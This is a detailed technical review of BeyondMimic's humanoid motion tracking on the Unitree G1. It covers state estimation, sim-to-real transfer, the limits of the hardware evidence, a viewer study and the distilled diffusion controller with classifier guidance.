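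A reward for keeping the centre of mass over the standing foot would get in the way of a sprint, in which the body has to move ahead of its foot. To avoid this, *Agility Meets Stability* (Pan, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies *HuB*-style balance rewards only to artificial balance motions. Its system, AMS, trains a single policy on 10,000 of these motions and more than 8,000 recordings of people. A program generates each artificial motion by choosing a pelvis height and a position for the raised foot, then computing a smooth movement that keeps the centre of mass over the other foot.

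Pan and colleagues compared AMS with OmniH2O and with their own version of HuB, which they built by putting HuB's reward into OmniH2O's framework. They also tested AMS without its main components. All the results come from simulation.

| Method | Success on human recordings | Success on artificial balances | Pose error on balances | Foot slip on balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMS | 99.7% | 99.95% | 37 mm | 30 mm/s |
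| *HuB*'s reward | 67.0% | 99.8% | 128 mm | 30 mm/s |
| OmniH2O | 98.5% | 99.8% | 57 mm | 38 mm/s |
| AMS without artificial balances | 99.6% | 94.5% | 72 mm | 47 mm/s |
| AMS with balance rewards on all motions | 99.6% | 99.9% | 41 mm | 95 mm/s |

*HuB*'s reward works well for balancing motions but fails on a third of the human recordings, which supports the idea that balancing and following human recordings are conflicting goals. AMS matched *HuB*'s foot slip while following both kinds of motion. Applying the balance rewards to every motion hardly changed the success rates, but the foot slipped three times as fast.

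These success rates are much easier to reach than *HuB*'s. Pan and colleagues count an attempt as a failure only if the robot strays more than 0.5 m from the reference on average, so it can put its other foot down and still succeed. This helps explain why OmniH2O scored 99.8% here and zero on *HuB*'s single-leg stand, although the training data differed too. On a real G1, the AMS policy danced, ran and performed a deep one-legged squat that was not in its training data, but Pan and colleagues don't say how many attempts were made.

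Zhou and colleagues applied a stricter test to 90 of AMS's artificial motions, requiring the robot to stand on one leg for about 3.3 seconds without hopping or putting the other foot down. Eight general policies for tracking many motions failed on all 90. The best of them stayed upright in 81% of attempts, but only by hopping or putting a foot down. Zhou and colleagues' own policy, DDC, succeeded on 89, but it had a considerable advantage because it had trained on 720 motions of the same kind.

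DDC's main idea is to calculate the velocity in the capture point as the difference between the velocities of the centre of mass and the standing foot. The robot has no sensor for how fast its pelvis moves through the room, and estimates of that speed drift. But both velocities include the pelvis's velocity, so the subtraction cancels it, and the result depends only on the joint sensors and the gyroscope. Removing this input cut DDC's success from 99% to 56%, and from 62% to 9% with realistic sensor noise. BeyondMimic's policy instead relies on an estimate of the pelvis's velocity.

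DDC is a specialist like *HuB*, and Zhou and colleagues leave it to future work to give general policies the same skill. To combine agility and stability, *BAT* (2026) instead switches between policies while the robot moves.

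## Sprinting and getting up from the floor: running the policy on the robot

The G1 sprinted out and back. As far as Liao and colleagues know, nobody had demonstrated this motion on a humanoid before, except possibly Boston Dynamics with its Atlas robot. The G1 also performed four clips of falling and getting up, about 73 seconds in total. The policies completed every fall-and-get-up recording in the second simulator. On the physical robot, however, getting up is the only tracked movement that the team names as a source of failures. They blame state estimation, the software that computes the robot's position, orientation and velocity from its own sensors.

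### From sensors to torques

At the policy's rate of 50 steps a second, one control cycle lasts 20 milliseconds. The August preprint doesn't state this rate, but the public training code uses it. A related training library, *unitree rl mjlab*, converts recordings from 30 to 50 frames a second, which gives the policy a new reference frame at every step. A cycle on the robot goes as follows:

1. Sensors in the joints measure 29 angles and speeds. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures how fast the body rotates and accelerates.
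2. The state estimator combines these measurements. It runs at 500 Hz, ten times for each step of the policy, so its latest result is at most about 2 milliseconds old.
3. The program looks up the current frame of the reference motion, computes the anchor error and puts together the policy's input.
4. The neural network computes 29 actions in less than 1 millisecond.
5. The program turns the actions into setpoints, and the motor controllers apply torques based on them until the next setpoints arrive.

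Short delays matter because the robot keeps moving while the program computes. A joint turning at 10 radians per second moves 0.01 radians in 1 millisecond, about the size of the calibration errors in training. In 20 milliseconds it moves 0.2 radians, or 11 degrees.

In these experiments, the robot's own processor ran the policy. HybridRobotics' *BeyondMimic Motion Tracking Inference*, the public deployment software, instead has users connect a computer to the robot with an Ethernet cable. The C++ software loads each policy from a single file that also contains the reference motion, the joint order, and the joints' stiffness and damping gains, so an operator can't accidentally combine a policy with the wrong gains. *H2 Whole-Body Motion Tracking Policy*, which describes a policy for another humanoid, keeps such constants in a separate file and warns that the wrong action scale makes the robot's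 behaviour unrelated to the reported results.

The deployment software builds on legged_control2, a toolbox for legged robots described in *legged control2 doc*. The toolbox can connect a controller to either a simulator or a physical robot, so an engineer can find a programming mistake, such as two swapped joints, in the MuJoCo simulator before it makes the real robot fall. The operator starts and stops the policy on the G1 with a remote control. An emergency button switches the joints to damping, so they resist movement without pulling towards any pose.

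The network's computing time is only part of the delay. Intel's *GEAR-SONIC Introduction* gives example timings for another humanoid controller, whose policy network takes 0.4 milliseconds on average. Preparing the network's input takes 0.7 milliseconds, partly because that step includes a second network. Liao and colleagues report only an upper limit of 1 millisecond for their network, and they don't report the total delay from sensor to motor.

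### Estimating position from the legs

BeyondMimic's tracking policies use no cameras around the room. The IMU alone cannot replace the cameras, because the program has to add up acceleration readings to get velocity and add up velocities to get position, so errors accumulate. If the accelerometer is off by 0.05 m/s², the estimated velocity is off by 0.5 m/s after ten seconds and the position by 2.5 m.

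The legs provide a correction. While a foot stands still on the floor, any movement of the foot relative to the pelvis must come from the pelvis. If r is the position of the foot relative to the pelvis, measured along fixed directions in the room, then

v_pelvis = −dr/dt.

During a sprint, a planted foot that moves backwards relative to the pelvis at 3 m/s means that the pelvis is moving forwards at 3 m/s. A Kalman filter combines this value with the one from the IMU. In simplified form,

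v_new = v_IMU + K (v_leg − v_IMU),

where K is a weight that depends on how reliable each source is. When both feet are in the air, a filter of this kind has only the IMU to go on. Those phases last a fraction of a second in a run, so the error has little time to grow before the next foot lands.

The filter also needs to know which foot is on the ground. Liao and colleagues use a generalized momentum observer, which infers outside forces from the robot's movement. Momentum changes only when a force acts, so

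contact forces = measured rate of change of momentum − effect of gravity and the motors.

Gravity pulls a 35 kg robot down with about 343 newtons. If the robot isn't accelerating up or down, something must be pushing it up with the same force. The program can extend this calculation to the joints to calculate which leg carries the load, without force sensors in the feet.

Even with perfect contact detection, the estimated position drifts. The joint sensors and the IMU would give the same readings if the robot stood two metres to the left and faced another wall. *LIKO* (2024), a paper on position tracking for two-legged robots, notes that a robot's internal sensors therefore cannot determine its absolute position or heading. They can determine its tilt, because gravity provides a fixed direction.

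### Correcting the path of a sprint

Suppose the robot comes out of the sprint's turn facing 10 degrees off course and takes three metres to correct its heading, which leaves it about half a metre to one side of the planned path. A policy that receives the anchor's position error can steer back gradually while it runs. If the team leaves out the position error and the linear velocity, the policy can still correct its heading, but it will run the rest of the way about half a metre from the path.

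This correction matters in a small test area, which Liao and colleagues mention as the reason for testing only selected clips on hardware. It cannot remove errors in the estimate itself, however. If the estimated position is the true position p plus a drift d, the policy receives

e = p_ref − (p + d).

When the policy has reduced e to zero, the robot is still a distance d from where it should be. Similarly, if the estimated heading is off by 5 degrees, the robot can run ten metres and end up 0.87 m to the side while its error input stays at zero.

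The policy can correct a stride that is too short because the leg measurements record the shorter movement. A sliding foot is harder to correct because the filter treats that foot as fixed and misses part of the slide. The sprint suits the system because only the feet touch the floor, and they slide very little. Liao and colleagues don't report how far the robot ended from its starting point, so we don't know how accurate the correction was.

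Amadio and Mingo Hoffman tested a G1 policy that receives neither the robot's position nor its linear velocity. Over 1,024 test motions in simulation, the pelvis was on average 20 cm from its place in the room, but the positions of the main body parts were off by only 4.4 cm. Lacking a position estimate therefore mainly affected where the robot was rather than its pose, at least for these motions, which included walking and dancing but were not chosen for speed.

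Other projects accept this loss too. All the G1 tracking tasks listed in *unitree rl mjlab* are versions without state estimation. In *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a policy without an estimate of the robot's position or velocity performed a 43-second dance routine on a different humanoid, the AgiBot X2 Ultra. A dance can still work if the robot ends up half a metre off, but position errors matter more when it is running towards a wall.

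### Why getting up is harder

When a robot gets up, its knees, forearms, hips and back may all touch the floor. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that these contacts make the task quite different from walking. The simulator needs an accurate model of the robot's whole outer shape, not just its feet. Walking also has a regular left-right pattern, whereas the policy in that paper had to learn the order of contacts without being shown it. This is easier for a BeyondMimic policy because the reference motion already shows how a person got up.

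Reinforcement learning also handles contacts better than some older methods. *ZEST* (2026), another project on transferring skills from simulation to robots, says that controllers based on an explicit model of the robot's physics demand more from modelling and state estimation. A learned policy can adjust when and where the robot touches the ground without a contact schedule. But BeyondMimic's policy still gets some of its inputs from a conventional estimator, which relies on fixed assumptions about contact.

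Liao and colleagues say their estimator assumes contact only at the end effectors (the hands and feet). When the robot pushes itself up with one knee on the floor, the foot behind it might swing through the air at 0.5 m/s. If the estimator attributes the force on the knee to that foot, it will treat the moving foot as fixed and calculate that the pelvis is moving at 0.5 m/s in the opposite direction. After 0.4 seconds, the position estimate will be wrong by 20 cm.

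Lying still can also cause errors. If no hand or foot carries weight, the filter has no leg measurement to correct the IMU. Over five seconds on the floor, the accelerometer error described earlier would add a false velocity of 0.25 m/s and a position error of about 0.6 m. The policy might then counteract movement that isn't happening and throw the robot off balance.

Boston Dynamics chose a way of getting up that suits Atlas's sensors. heise's *Boston Dynamics explains the peculiar getting-up of the humanoid Atlas robot* reports that Atlas, which lacks a whole-body sense of touch, brings its feet up beside its upper body without letting them touch anything on the way, so that its foot sensors can measure accurately when it rises. If the robot detects a faulty reading, it can stop and lie down again. BeyondMimic's robot has less freedom because it has to follow a recording of a person, who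 puts their knees and forearms wherever is convenient.

### Two remedies and the failures that remain

For get-ups, Liao and colleagues either added a laser scanner (lidar) or removed the inputs that depend on the position estimate. The lidar measures distances to surrounding surfaces, and software combines successive scans with IMU data to calculate how the robot has moved. This method, called lidar-inertial odometry, works regardless of which part of the robot touches the floor, so the position error can remain a useful input during a get-up, provided the lidar can scan enough of the room. It may cover much less when it is close to the floor or turned towards it.

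A simpler option is to remove the anchor's position error and the pelvis's linear velocity from the policy's inputs, so that mistakes in those two quantities cannot affect its actions. The policy still receives the orientation error, the rotation speed and all the joint measurements. For getting up, the robot's exact place in the room hardly matters. Losing the velocity is more serious, because the policy has no record of past steps to estimate it from, only the current joint speeds, the rotation speed and its last action.

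The preprint doesn't specify which remedy the team used for each of the four clips or compare the two remedies. It reports that state estimation drift still caused occasional failures, especially during get-ups, but doesn't give the number of attempts or falls. A policy without the affected inputs should be largely unaffected by this drift, so most failures probably occurred with policies that still received the estimate. Liao and colleagues leave an estimator that works for all these movements to future work.

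*HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* describes another approach, which is to train the policy on wrong position estimates. During training, the program adds an error ε to the measured position of the pelvis before it calculates where the targets lie relative to the robot:

p_local = Rᵀ (p_goal − (p_pelvis + ε)),

where R is the pelvis's orientation. The same ε shifts every target, as a real localization error would, while the simulated robot itself stays where it is. Noise added separately to each target would be less realistic, because the policy could average some of it out. This method might help a robot tolerate a wrong position during a get-up, but it doesn't cover a false velocity.

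### The authors' explanation for the small gap

Liao and colleagues write that their good sim-to-real transfer "likely" comes from accurate modelling with limited and targeted randomization, the design of the observations and actions, and fast C++ software. Unlike ASAP, they didn't fit the simulator to recordings from the robot. In the later version, they used the manufacturer's figures for the robot's physical properties.

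The explanation is plausible, but none of it comes from a controlled experiment. In the August preprint, the team removed only one part of the tracking method to test its effect. That part was adaptive sampling, which affects training, and they tested it in simulation. The successful clips show only that the combination works on the robot. To find out which parts good transfer depends on, the team would have had to change one factor at a time and run the resulting policies on the robot.

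A 2025 review by Aljalbout and colleagues divides the causes of the sim-to-real gap into dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design. The explanation in BeyondMimic touches on all four. Other groups have since tested some of its individual choices, though seldom on a physical G1.

#### Joint settings and observations

Amadio and Mingo Hoffman compared BeyondMimic's joint gains and action scales with a stiffer set from other humanoid projects. In simulation, neither set gave clearly better tracking, but the stiffer set raised the average peak torque by 13%, and by 41% in the upper body.

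They then ran both policies on a real G1. Both completed the movements, but in a matched crouch the stiffer joints made the ankles oscillate more and raised the highest torque from 54.5 to 75.2 N m. The average torque over all joints barely changed. These results support the claim that softer joints help on hardware. However, the detailed comparison covers only one crouch, and the experiment changed the gains and the action scales together. Smaller torque peaks may matter more in a sprint, where the motors work closer to their limits.

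Amadio and Mingo Hoffman also changed the policy's inputs and how it sends commands. Their standard policy uses ten past time steps and adds its actions to the reference joint angles. The table shows how much the average errors changed in simulation.

| Change to the standard policy | Same choice as BeyondMimic? | Pelvis position | Pelvis orientation | Body positions | Joint speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
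| No past time steps | Yes | +38% | +50% | +10% | +17% |
| Twenty past time steps | No | −6% | −7% | +1% | +4% |
| No joint speeds from the reference | No | +7% | +14% | +9% | +15% |
| Actions added to a fixed pose | Yes | +1% | −5% | +5% | 0% |

The results support giving the policy the reference joint speeds, as BeyondMimic does. They count against leaving out history, but the comparison isn't quite fair to BeyondMimic. Its full policy receives an estimate of the robot's velocity, while the other team's policy has to infer it from past movements. When Liao and colleagues remove that estimate for a get-up, their policy becomes much more like the worst one in the table. Adding a short history might therefore help most when the policy has no velocity estimate. Every version completed all 1,024 motions in simulation without falling, so the choice of inputs mainly affected accuracy.

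#### How much to randomize

Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's policy also transferred to the robot without any training on hardware data. During training, they varied floor friction and the torso's centre of mass, pushed the robot and added noise to the sensor readings, with ranges close to BeyondMimic's. The real G1 recovered from being pushed and dragged, and did squats on a soft mattress, which it had not encountered in training. This is good evidence from a separate team that a short list of randomisations can be enough for transfer.

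A longer list of randomizations can work too. *LocoMuJoCo* relied heavily on randomization for the policy that danced on the AgiBot. *HoloMotion-2* varies the joint gains by 10% and delays commands by up to 10 milliseconds. Neither result shows that these additions were necessary, and the projects differ too much to tell whether BeyondMimic's shorter list gives better movement.

Amadio and Mingo Hoffman isolated one kind of variation in a hardware test. They trained two otherwise matched policies, one of them with random forces on the hands, and then hung weights from the real robot's right hand. With a 4 kg weight, the elbow moved 15.5 degrees from its unloaded position under the policy trained without hand forces, and 6.6 degrees under the policy trained with them. The second policy also held 6 kg. They ran each policy only once, but the difference is large. The result fits the advice to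 randomize what the robot will encounter, and shows that BeyondMimic's list of randomizations would probably need an addition for carrying things.

#### The model of the robot

Evidence on how much an accurate model helps is mixed. In *From Simulation to Reality*, Zakka (2026) warns that an inaccurate model can prevent transfer however good the training is. In one experiment, fitting a robot arm's model to measurements reduced the arm's drift about a thousandfold when its motors had to hold it up against gravity. But that task depends directly on the calculated torques, whereas a tracking policy can correct its commands 50 times a second, so the result is probably weak evidence of how much a G1 would benefit.

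Some errors in the model seem harmless. *H2 Whole-Body Motion Tracking Policy* had no published figures for the rotor inertia of the robot's motors, so its developer used values from the G1. Varying the simulated inertia from half to three times those values changed the success rate over 500 motions by less than two percentage points. The test varied only one property, and only in simulation, but a manufacturer's own figures would probably be off by far less than a factor of three.

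Errors in how the simulator models the motors can matter more. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) reports that policies for the four-legged Unitree Go1 transferred poorly until the simulator used a neural network to model its motors. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* found that the real robot's movements still differed substantially from the simulation after training with randomized gains, friction and inertia. A network that learned corrections from robot data closed more of the gap. These robots have different motors and tasks from the G1, so the results don't contradict BeyondMimic's, but they do make it risky to assume that the manufacturer's figures will be enough for another robot.

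*AGILE* (2026), whose tasks include getting two humanoids to stand up and a G1 to dance, had similar problems with motor modelling and contacts during development, and some of its policies demanded movements that the real motors couldn't follow. The team solved these problems with randomization and penalties on the policy rather than by fitting the simulator to the robot. That supports BeyondMimic's general approach, though the team judged its hardware results by eye because it had no motion-capture system.

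Fitting is also limited because, as *ASAP* points out, engineers have to choose which physical properties to calibrate beforehand, and the real error may lie outside that list. BeyondMimic shows that a G1 can complete difficult motions without calibration. It doesn't rule out a benefit from calibration, since it reports neither a fitted version nor tracking errors in millimetres on the robot.

#### Fast software

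The role of the C++ software is the least tested part of the explanation. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman ran their policy on a laptop connected to the G1 by cable, at the same 50 Hz and without smoothing the commands, so the policy doesn't have to run on the robot's own processor. Low delay may still matter for BeyondMimic because its tracking policies train without any listed command delay, whereas *HoloMotion-2* prepares its policy for delays of up to 10 milliseconds. Liao and colleagues don't report how much delay their policies can tolerate. A simple test would be to add a few milliseconds at a time to the real control loop and repeat the sprint until the robot fell.

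## Thirty clips and 77 viewers: what was tested on the physical robot

In the later version, Liao and colleagues trained policies on about 2.5 hours of human motion and ran 30 clips on the physical G1, according to the research index Frontier. The training took place in simulation, and the robot itself performed much less than 2.5 hours of motion. The August 2025 preprint shows this difference more clearly because it lists its hardware clips one by one.

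### From long recordings to short excerpts

In August, Liao and colleagues tested their policies on 25 long reference motions in a second simulator, MuJoCo, and the policies completed all of them. This sim-to-sim test can reveal whether a policy depends on quirks of the training simulator, such as how it computes contact between a foot and the floor, but it can't reveal errors that both simulators share. For example, if both overestimate the strength of the knee motor, a policy could work in both simulators but make the physical robot fall.

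The hardware test used 29 clips. Four were the short clips borrowed from other projects, and the other 25 were excerpts from the long recordings. The team looked for excerpts that would fit in the small test area. The team also chose difficult ones, with fast movements or many contacts.

| Type of motion | Long recordings completed in simulation | Clips on the robot | Length of the clips |
|---|---|---|---|
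| Walking | 6 | 8 | 5.5 to 57 s |
| Dancing | 7 | 5 | 20, 118 and 120 s, one whole recording and the end of another |
| Running | 4 | 3 | 11, 37 and 50 s |
| Jumping | 3 | 3 | 10, 18 and 21 s |
| Fighting and sports | 5 | 2 | 8.6 s and the end of one recording |
| Falling and getting up | 3 | 4 | 15 to 21 s |
| Short clips from other projects | 4 short clips | 4 | Whole clips |

The long recordings in the table add up to 28, but the preprint's text gives 25. Liao and colleagues don't explain the difference, which doesn't affect the number of hardware clips.

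The robot performed roughly 15 minutes of motion in total, around half of it dancing. That is about a fifth of what the policies completed in simulation. The median excerpt from a long recording lasts 20 seconds, and the robot performed only one long recording, dance1_subject2, from beginning to end. It also performed two dance excerpts of about two minutes each. The evidence that a real G1 can keep moving for minutes without a pause therefore comes almost entirely from dancing. The longest running clip lasts 50 seconds and the longest jumping clip lasts 21.

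The robot's estimate of its own position drifts and its motors heat up over time, and a 20-second excerpt gives these problems less time to cause a fall. Choosing clips that fit into a small area also tends to exclude those that travel furthest, in which a small heading error takes the robot far off its path. On the other hand, the team picked hard passages, so a typical 20 seconds of the same recordings would probably be easier. The 29 clips are not a representative sample, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the full recordings the robot would complete.

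Nineteen of the 25 excerpts also start partway through a recording; one running excerpt begins 167 seconds in. In the preprint, Liao and colleagues don't explain how the robot gets from standing still to the reference's pose and speed at that moment. This may be a weak point, because in the later version they list stumbling at the start and end of motions among the system's failures.

### The variety of movements

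The movements still vary widely. Besides the sprint, Liao and colleagues list several other movements as likely firsts for a humanoid, including the spinning jumps, hopping on one leg and on both, and two cartwheels in a row. The robot also performed less athletic movements with a recognisable style. It moonwalked, danced the Charleston, walked like an elderly person, went from walking to crawling, and imitated badminton and tennis players.

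These slower movements test whether the robot can reproduce a style, whereas the hard part of a cartwheel is completing it. A robot could cross the room without falling and still lose the stoop and short steps that make a walk look old. Liao and colleagues write that the results are "instantly recognizable to casual observers", but the August preprint describes no test with observers, so this was the team's own impression.

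The later version has only one more hardware clip, although the amount of motion used for training roughly doubled. More than one clip may have changed, because the aerial cartwheels, spin kicks and flip kicks in the revised abstract don't appear in the August list of hardware clips. If all three are among the 30 clips, the team must have dropped or combined some of the earlier ones.

### How often the robot succeeded

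In the August preprint, Liao and colleagues give no success rate for any hardware clip and don't say how many times they tried each one. They write that the robot does the 360-degree spinning jump "fluidly and reliably", but the only repetitions they count are five runs in a row of the Ronaldo celebration and the side kick.

A list of completed clips is weak evidence of reliability if the team could repeat a clip until it worked. Suppose a robot falls in half of its attempts and the team allows up to n attempts per clip. The chance that it completes all 29 clips at least once is

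P = (1 − 0.5ⁿ)²⁹.

P is practically zero with one attempt per clip, about 40% with five, and 97% with ten. A robot that falls half the time could therefore produce the same list as one that almost never falls. Nothing suggests that BeyondMimic's robot fell this often, but the preprint doesn't report the numbers needed to rule it out.

Frontier's summary of the later version contains no success rates for the hardware clips either. The rates it quotes are for the distilled model in simulation.

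A laboratory could get better numbers with some effort. If the robot completed a clip 20 times out of 20, readers could be 95% confident that its true success rate was above 86%. Making 20 attempts at each of the 29 clips would take about five hours of motion, plus the time to reset the robot. Damage to the hardware might be a bigger problem than the time, since two G1s broke while the ASAP team collected its data. An easier option is to report the attempts a team has made anyway. *HuB* reports only five attempts per task, but readers can see that one of the five Swallow Balances failed.

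### The floor and the robot

Liao and colleagues mention a test field with limited space but don't describe its floor. In training, they vary the floor's friction but list no variation in its shape. The reference motions also fit only level ground, because the targets keep the recorded heights. On a floor that rises by two degrees, a robot that runs five metres ends up about 17 cm higher than its reference. The policy has no camera image or height map, so it can respond to the slope only after the feet have landed. The tests therefore give no evidence about slopes, stairs or rough ground. The G1 Moves robot fell on a slightly slanted driveway, which suggests that this training recipe needs some additions before it can handle such ground.

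The team tested only the G1. BeyondMimic's rule for joint gains should make the method easier to move to another humanoid, but the August preprint includes no such test. Liao and colleagues expected people to be able to reproduce the results with their code "on other robots of the same type", meaning other G1s. This also needs testing, because two robots of the same model can differ in wear and calibration. The preprint doesn't report how many G1s the team used, how hot their motors became or whether any broke.

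### What 77 viewers preferred

A robot can complete a clip without moving well. In August, Liao and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art motion quality without measuring it on the robot. The later version includes a viewer study. According to Frontier, 77 people compared BeyondMimic's tracked walking and running with the movement produced by Unitree's built-in controller, and judged BeyondMimic's more human-like and natural 70.8% of the time.

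商傳媒 describes the 70.8% as a share of comparisons rather than of people, and the arithmetic supports this. If each of the 77 viewers had voted once, the closest possible results would be 70.1% (54 votes) and 71.4% (55 votes). Two votes per viewer, perhaps one for walking and one for running, would give 70.8% if 109 of the 154 votes went to BeyondMimic. Four votes per viewer could also give 70.8%.

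Neither Frontier nor 商傳媒 reports how the team recruited the viewers, how many clips it showed them, exactly what it asked or whether they could answer "no difference". Both give only the overall figure of 70.8%, without separate figures for walking and running. If walking and running had equal numbers of votes, the split could be about 71% for each, or 90% for walking and 52% for running. In the second case, viewers would have seen hardly any difference between the two runs.

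The preference is unlikely to be a matter of chance. Votes from the same person tend to resemble each other, so a cautious estimate counts 77 independent votes however many each viewer cast. The margin of error is then

1.96 × √(0.708 × 0.292 / 77) ≈ 0.10,

which puts the true share between about 61% and 81%, well above the 50% expected if viewers had no preference. But this margin covers only the choice of viewers. If all 77 watched the same two or three pairs of videos, the result could still depend on those videos, for example because one of them showed the built-in controller making an awkward turn.

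The share also measures how often viewers preferred BeyondMimic, not how much better they thought it was. A common statistical model for such comparisons assumes that every viewing leaves an impression of human-likeness that varies randomly around an average. The share of votes for the better controller is then

P = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of a single impression. A share of 70.8% gives d ≈ 0.77. For comparison, d would be about 2.3 if viewers preferred BeyondMimic 95% of the time. On this model the difference is real but moderate, and it leaves plenty of cases in which viewers found the built-in controller at least as human.

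### A modest opponent

The built-in controller has to follow an operator's commands and keep the robot upright, whereas BeyondMimic's tracking policies are rewarded for copying a recorded person, so viewers would probably find their motion more human. The study mainly confirms that the motion keeps the recording's human style through retargeting, training and transfer to the robot. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show how BeyondMimic compares with other tracking methods.

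Unitree also appears to care about human-likeness, though. heise online's *Unitree G1 robot puts on an exceptionally smooth dance performance* reports that Unitree used motion data from LAFAN1, the source of most of BeyondMimic's references, to make the G1 move more naturally in a dance video. When the article appeared, it was unclear when customers would get this update. The strength of the Unitree baseline therefore depends on which version of Unitree's software the study used, and neither account of the study specifies it.

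In their revised abstract, Liao and colleagues claim "state-of-the-art human-like performance". A comparison with a manufacturer's walking controller can't establish that; viewers would have to compare BeyondMimic with other systems that imitate people, such as ASAP or KungfuBot, on the same motions. The study also covers only walking and running, so it doesn't show how viewers would rate the dances, kicks and cartwheels for which BeyondMimic is best known.

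A comparison between two robots also can't show how close either comes to moving like a person, since viewers may prefer one of two clumsy walks. *Towards Motion Turing Test* describes a study in which 30 annotators rated 1,000 motion sequences for human-likeness on a scale from 0 to 5. The sequences came from 11 humanoid models and 10 people and covered 15 kinds of action. The researchers first converted every sequence to the same digital body so that the annotators could judge only the movement. The humanoid motions still differed noticeably from the human ones. BeyondMimic's comparison with the built-in controller partly avoids the problem of appearance because both controllers run on a G1, but a clip of the original human performer, shown on the same digital body, would have shown viewers how the robot was supposed to move.

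A robot whose motion looks perfectly human might still differ from a person mechanically. Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits*, compared people with a humanoid under a modern controller at 28 walking speeds. They measured both movements and forces, and found significant differences across speeds although the robot's walk looked human. Viewers can't see the torque in a knee or the energy a step uses. The reference motion contains no forces either, so a policy can produce a human-looking stride with forces quite unlike a person's. This hardly matters for a dance, but if the aim is a robot that walks as efficiently as a person, researchers need to measure forces and energy as well as viewers' preferences.

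## One model distilled from the trackers: steering, avoiding obstacles and changing skills

A tracking policy can only follow its recording. To make the robot steerable, Liao and colleagues distil many tracking policies into a single neural network, a diffusion model. It generates the next fraction of a second of movement, along with the joint commands that produce it. The operator can set a goal while the robot is moving, and a formula steers the generated movement towards it without changing the network's weights.

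In August 2025 this model could only walk. The team had trained it on walking motions from LAFAN1 and AMASS, another motion-capture collection. The G1 therefore used one network to turn cartwheels and a different one to follow a joystick. The November revision extends the model to running and acrobatic movements.

### Why the model generates movement and commands together

The design comes from Diffuse-CLoC, a method for animated characters. Its developers include Xiaoyu Huang, Takara Truong and Koushil Sreenath, who also worked on BeyondMimic. Diffuse-CLoC is meant to combine the strengths of two older designs.

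In one of those designs, a diffusion model plans a movement and a separate controller carries it out. The planner generates only poses, so it may produce a turn that the controller never practised and can't follow. Choosing how often to plan is also hard. A robot that rarely replans reacts late when an obstacle moves, but one that replans constantly may keep switching between passing it on the left and on the right.

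Other systems, such as Diffusion Policy, generate only actions and need no separate controller. A related system, DiffuseLoco, made a four-legged robot change smoothly between gaits. But an action is a list of joint setpoints, and no simple formula compares it with a goal about positions, such as "walk to the door", so a new goal usually requires new training. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation that helped fund BeyondMimic, also notes that action-only models can't do inpainting, in which a model fills the gaps between known parts of a movement.

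Diffuse-CLoC generates states and actions as one sequence. A goal can steer the predicted states, such as the position of the pelvis, and the actions change to match because the model has learned which actions go with which states. The earlier Diffuser also generated both but was not very robust, and Decision Diffuser computed actions from the states instead of generating them. Diffuse-CLoC got better results by learning from robust controllers. In the RAI Institute's examples, it makes animated characters avoid moving obstacles and move their right hand to a target, and it fills in the movement between given poses. BeyondMimic applies the method to a physical humanoid, which has to estimate its own state and can't pause while the computer plans.

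### From tracking policies to training data

Building and running the distilled model takes these steps:

1. The team trains a tracking policy for each motion, as before, but with random delays between each command and its effect.
2. It runs the finished policies in simulation, again with randomized physics, and records the robot's states and the policies' actions.
3. In the later version, a second network compresses the actions into shorter lists of numbers.
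4. The team trains the diffusion model to generate short stretches of the recorded data.
5. On the robot, the model generates a short future, the program carries out the beginning of it, and the model plans again from the latest measurements.

The randomization in the second step gives the model examples of recovery. If every simulated walk went perfectly, the data would never show the robot slipping or starting to tip. With varied physics, the robot drifts from the reference motion and the tracking policy brings it back, so the model can learn those corrections.

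The first step includes delays because the diffusion model takes about 20 milliseconds to compute a plan, while a tracking policy computes its action in under a millisecond. Since the tracking policies learned to act with a delay, the actions they demonstrate should still work when they arrive a little late.

The distilled model receives the robot's current state and the four previous states and actions, but not the reference motion that a tracking policy receives. It needs this history to infer what the reference would have shown, such as that the left foot is about to land.

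### From random noise to a step

In the August version, the model predicts 16 time steps ahead. The stretch it generates is

τ = [aₜ, sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁, …, sₜ₊₁₆, aₜ₊₁₆],

where s is a state, a is an action and t is the present. Training scores only the first eight actions, since the program will replace the later ones with a new plan anyway.

During training, the program takes a recorded stretch and adds random noise to it. The network f receives the noisy version τᵏ, the recent history O and the noise level k, and learns to recover the original by minimising the average of

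‖f(τᵏ, O, k) − τ‖².

To generate a new movement, the program starts from pure noise and cleans it up in 20 rounds. In each round, the network estimates the clean movement, then the program removes part of the remaining noise and usually adds a little fresh noise. States and actions have separate noise levels, so the program can clean up one faster than the other.

Working in rounds lets the model choose between alternatives. Imagine that people in the recordings turn left half the time and right half the time from the same position. A network that predicted the movement in one go, with the same squared error, would output the average and walk straight ahead. Now write +1 for the left turn and −1 for the right. If x is a noisy value and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the best estimate of the original is

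tanh(x/σ²).

For x = 0.3 and σ = 1, the estimate is 0.29, which leans slightly to the left. If x is still 0.3 when the noise has fallen to σ = 0.3, the estimate is 0.997, a definite left turn. The early rounds shift the movement towards one side, and the later rounds make that direction definite. Different starting noise could have led to a turn to the right.

### How a goal changes the movement

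Without a goal, the model generates movements that are likely given its training data and the robot's recent history. If p(τ) is the probability of a movement, steering requires p(τ | goal), the probability of that movement among those that meet the goal. By Bayes' rule,

p(τ | goal) = p(τ) p(goal | τ) / p(goal).

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The program needs the gradient, the direction in which changing τ raises the probability fastest. Since p(goal) doesn't depend on τ, it drops out:

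∇ log p(τ | goal) = ∇ log p(τ) + ∇ log p(goal | τ).

The network already supplies the first term, because removing noise moves τ towards likely movements. For the second term, Liao and colleagues choose a cost G(τ) that is lower the better the movement meets the goal, and set p(goal | τ) proportional to exp(−G(τ)). The logarithm of that is −G(τ) plus a constant, so

∇ log p(τ | goal) = ∇ log p(τ) − ∇G(τ).

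In each denoising round, the program therefore combines the network's correction with a push that lowers the cost. This is called classifier guidance because early image generators used a trained classifier to compute the push. BeyondMimic uses a formula instead, so a new goal needs no training as long as someone can write it as a cost with a gradient. To pursue two goals at once, the program adds their costs.

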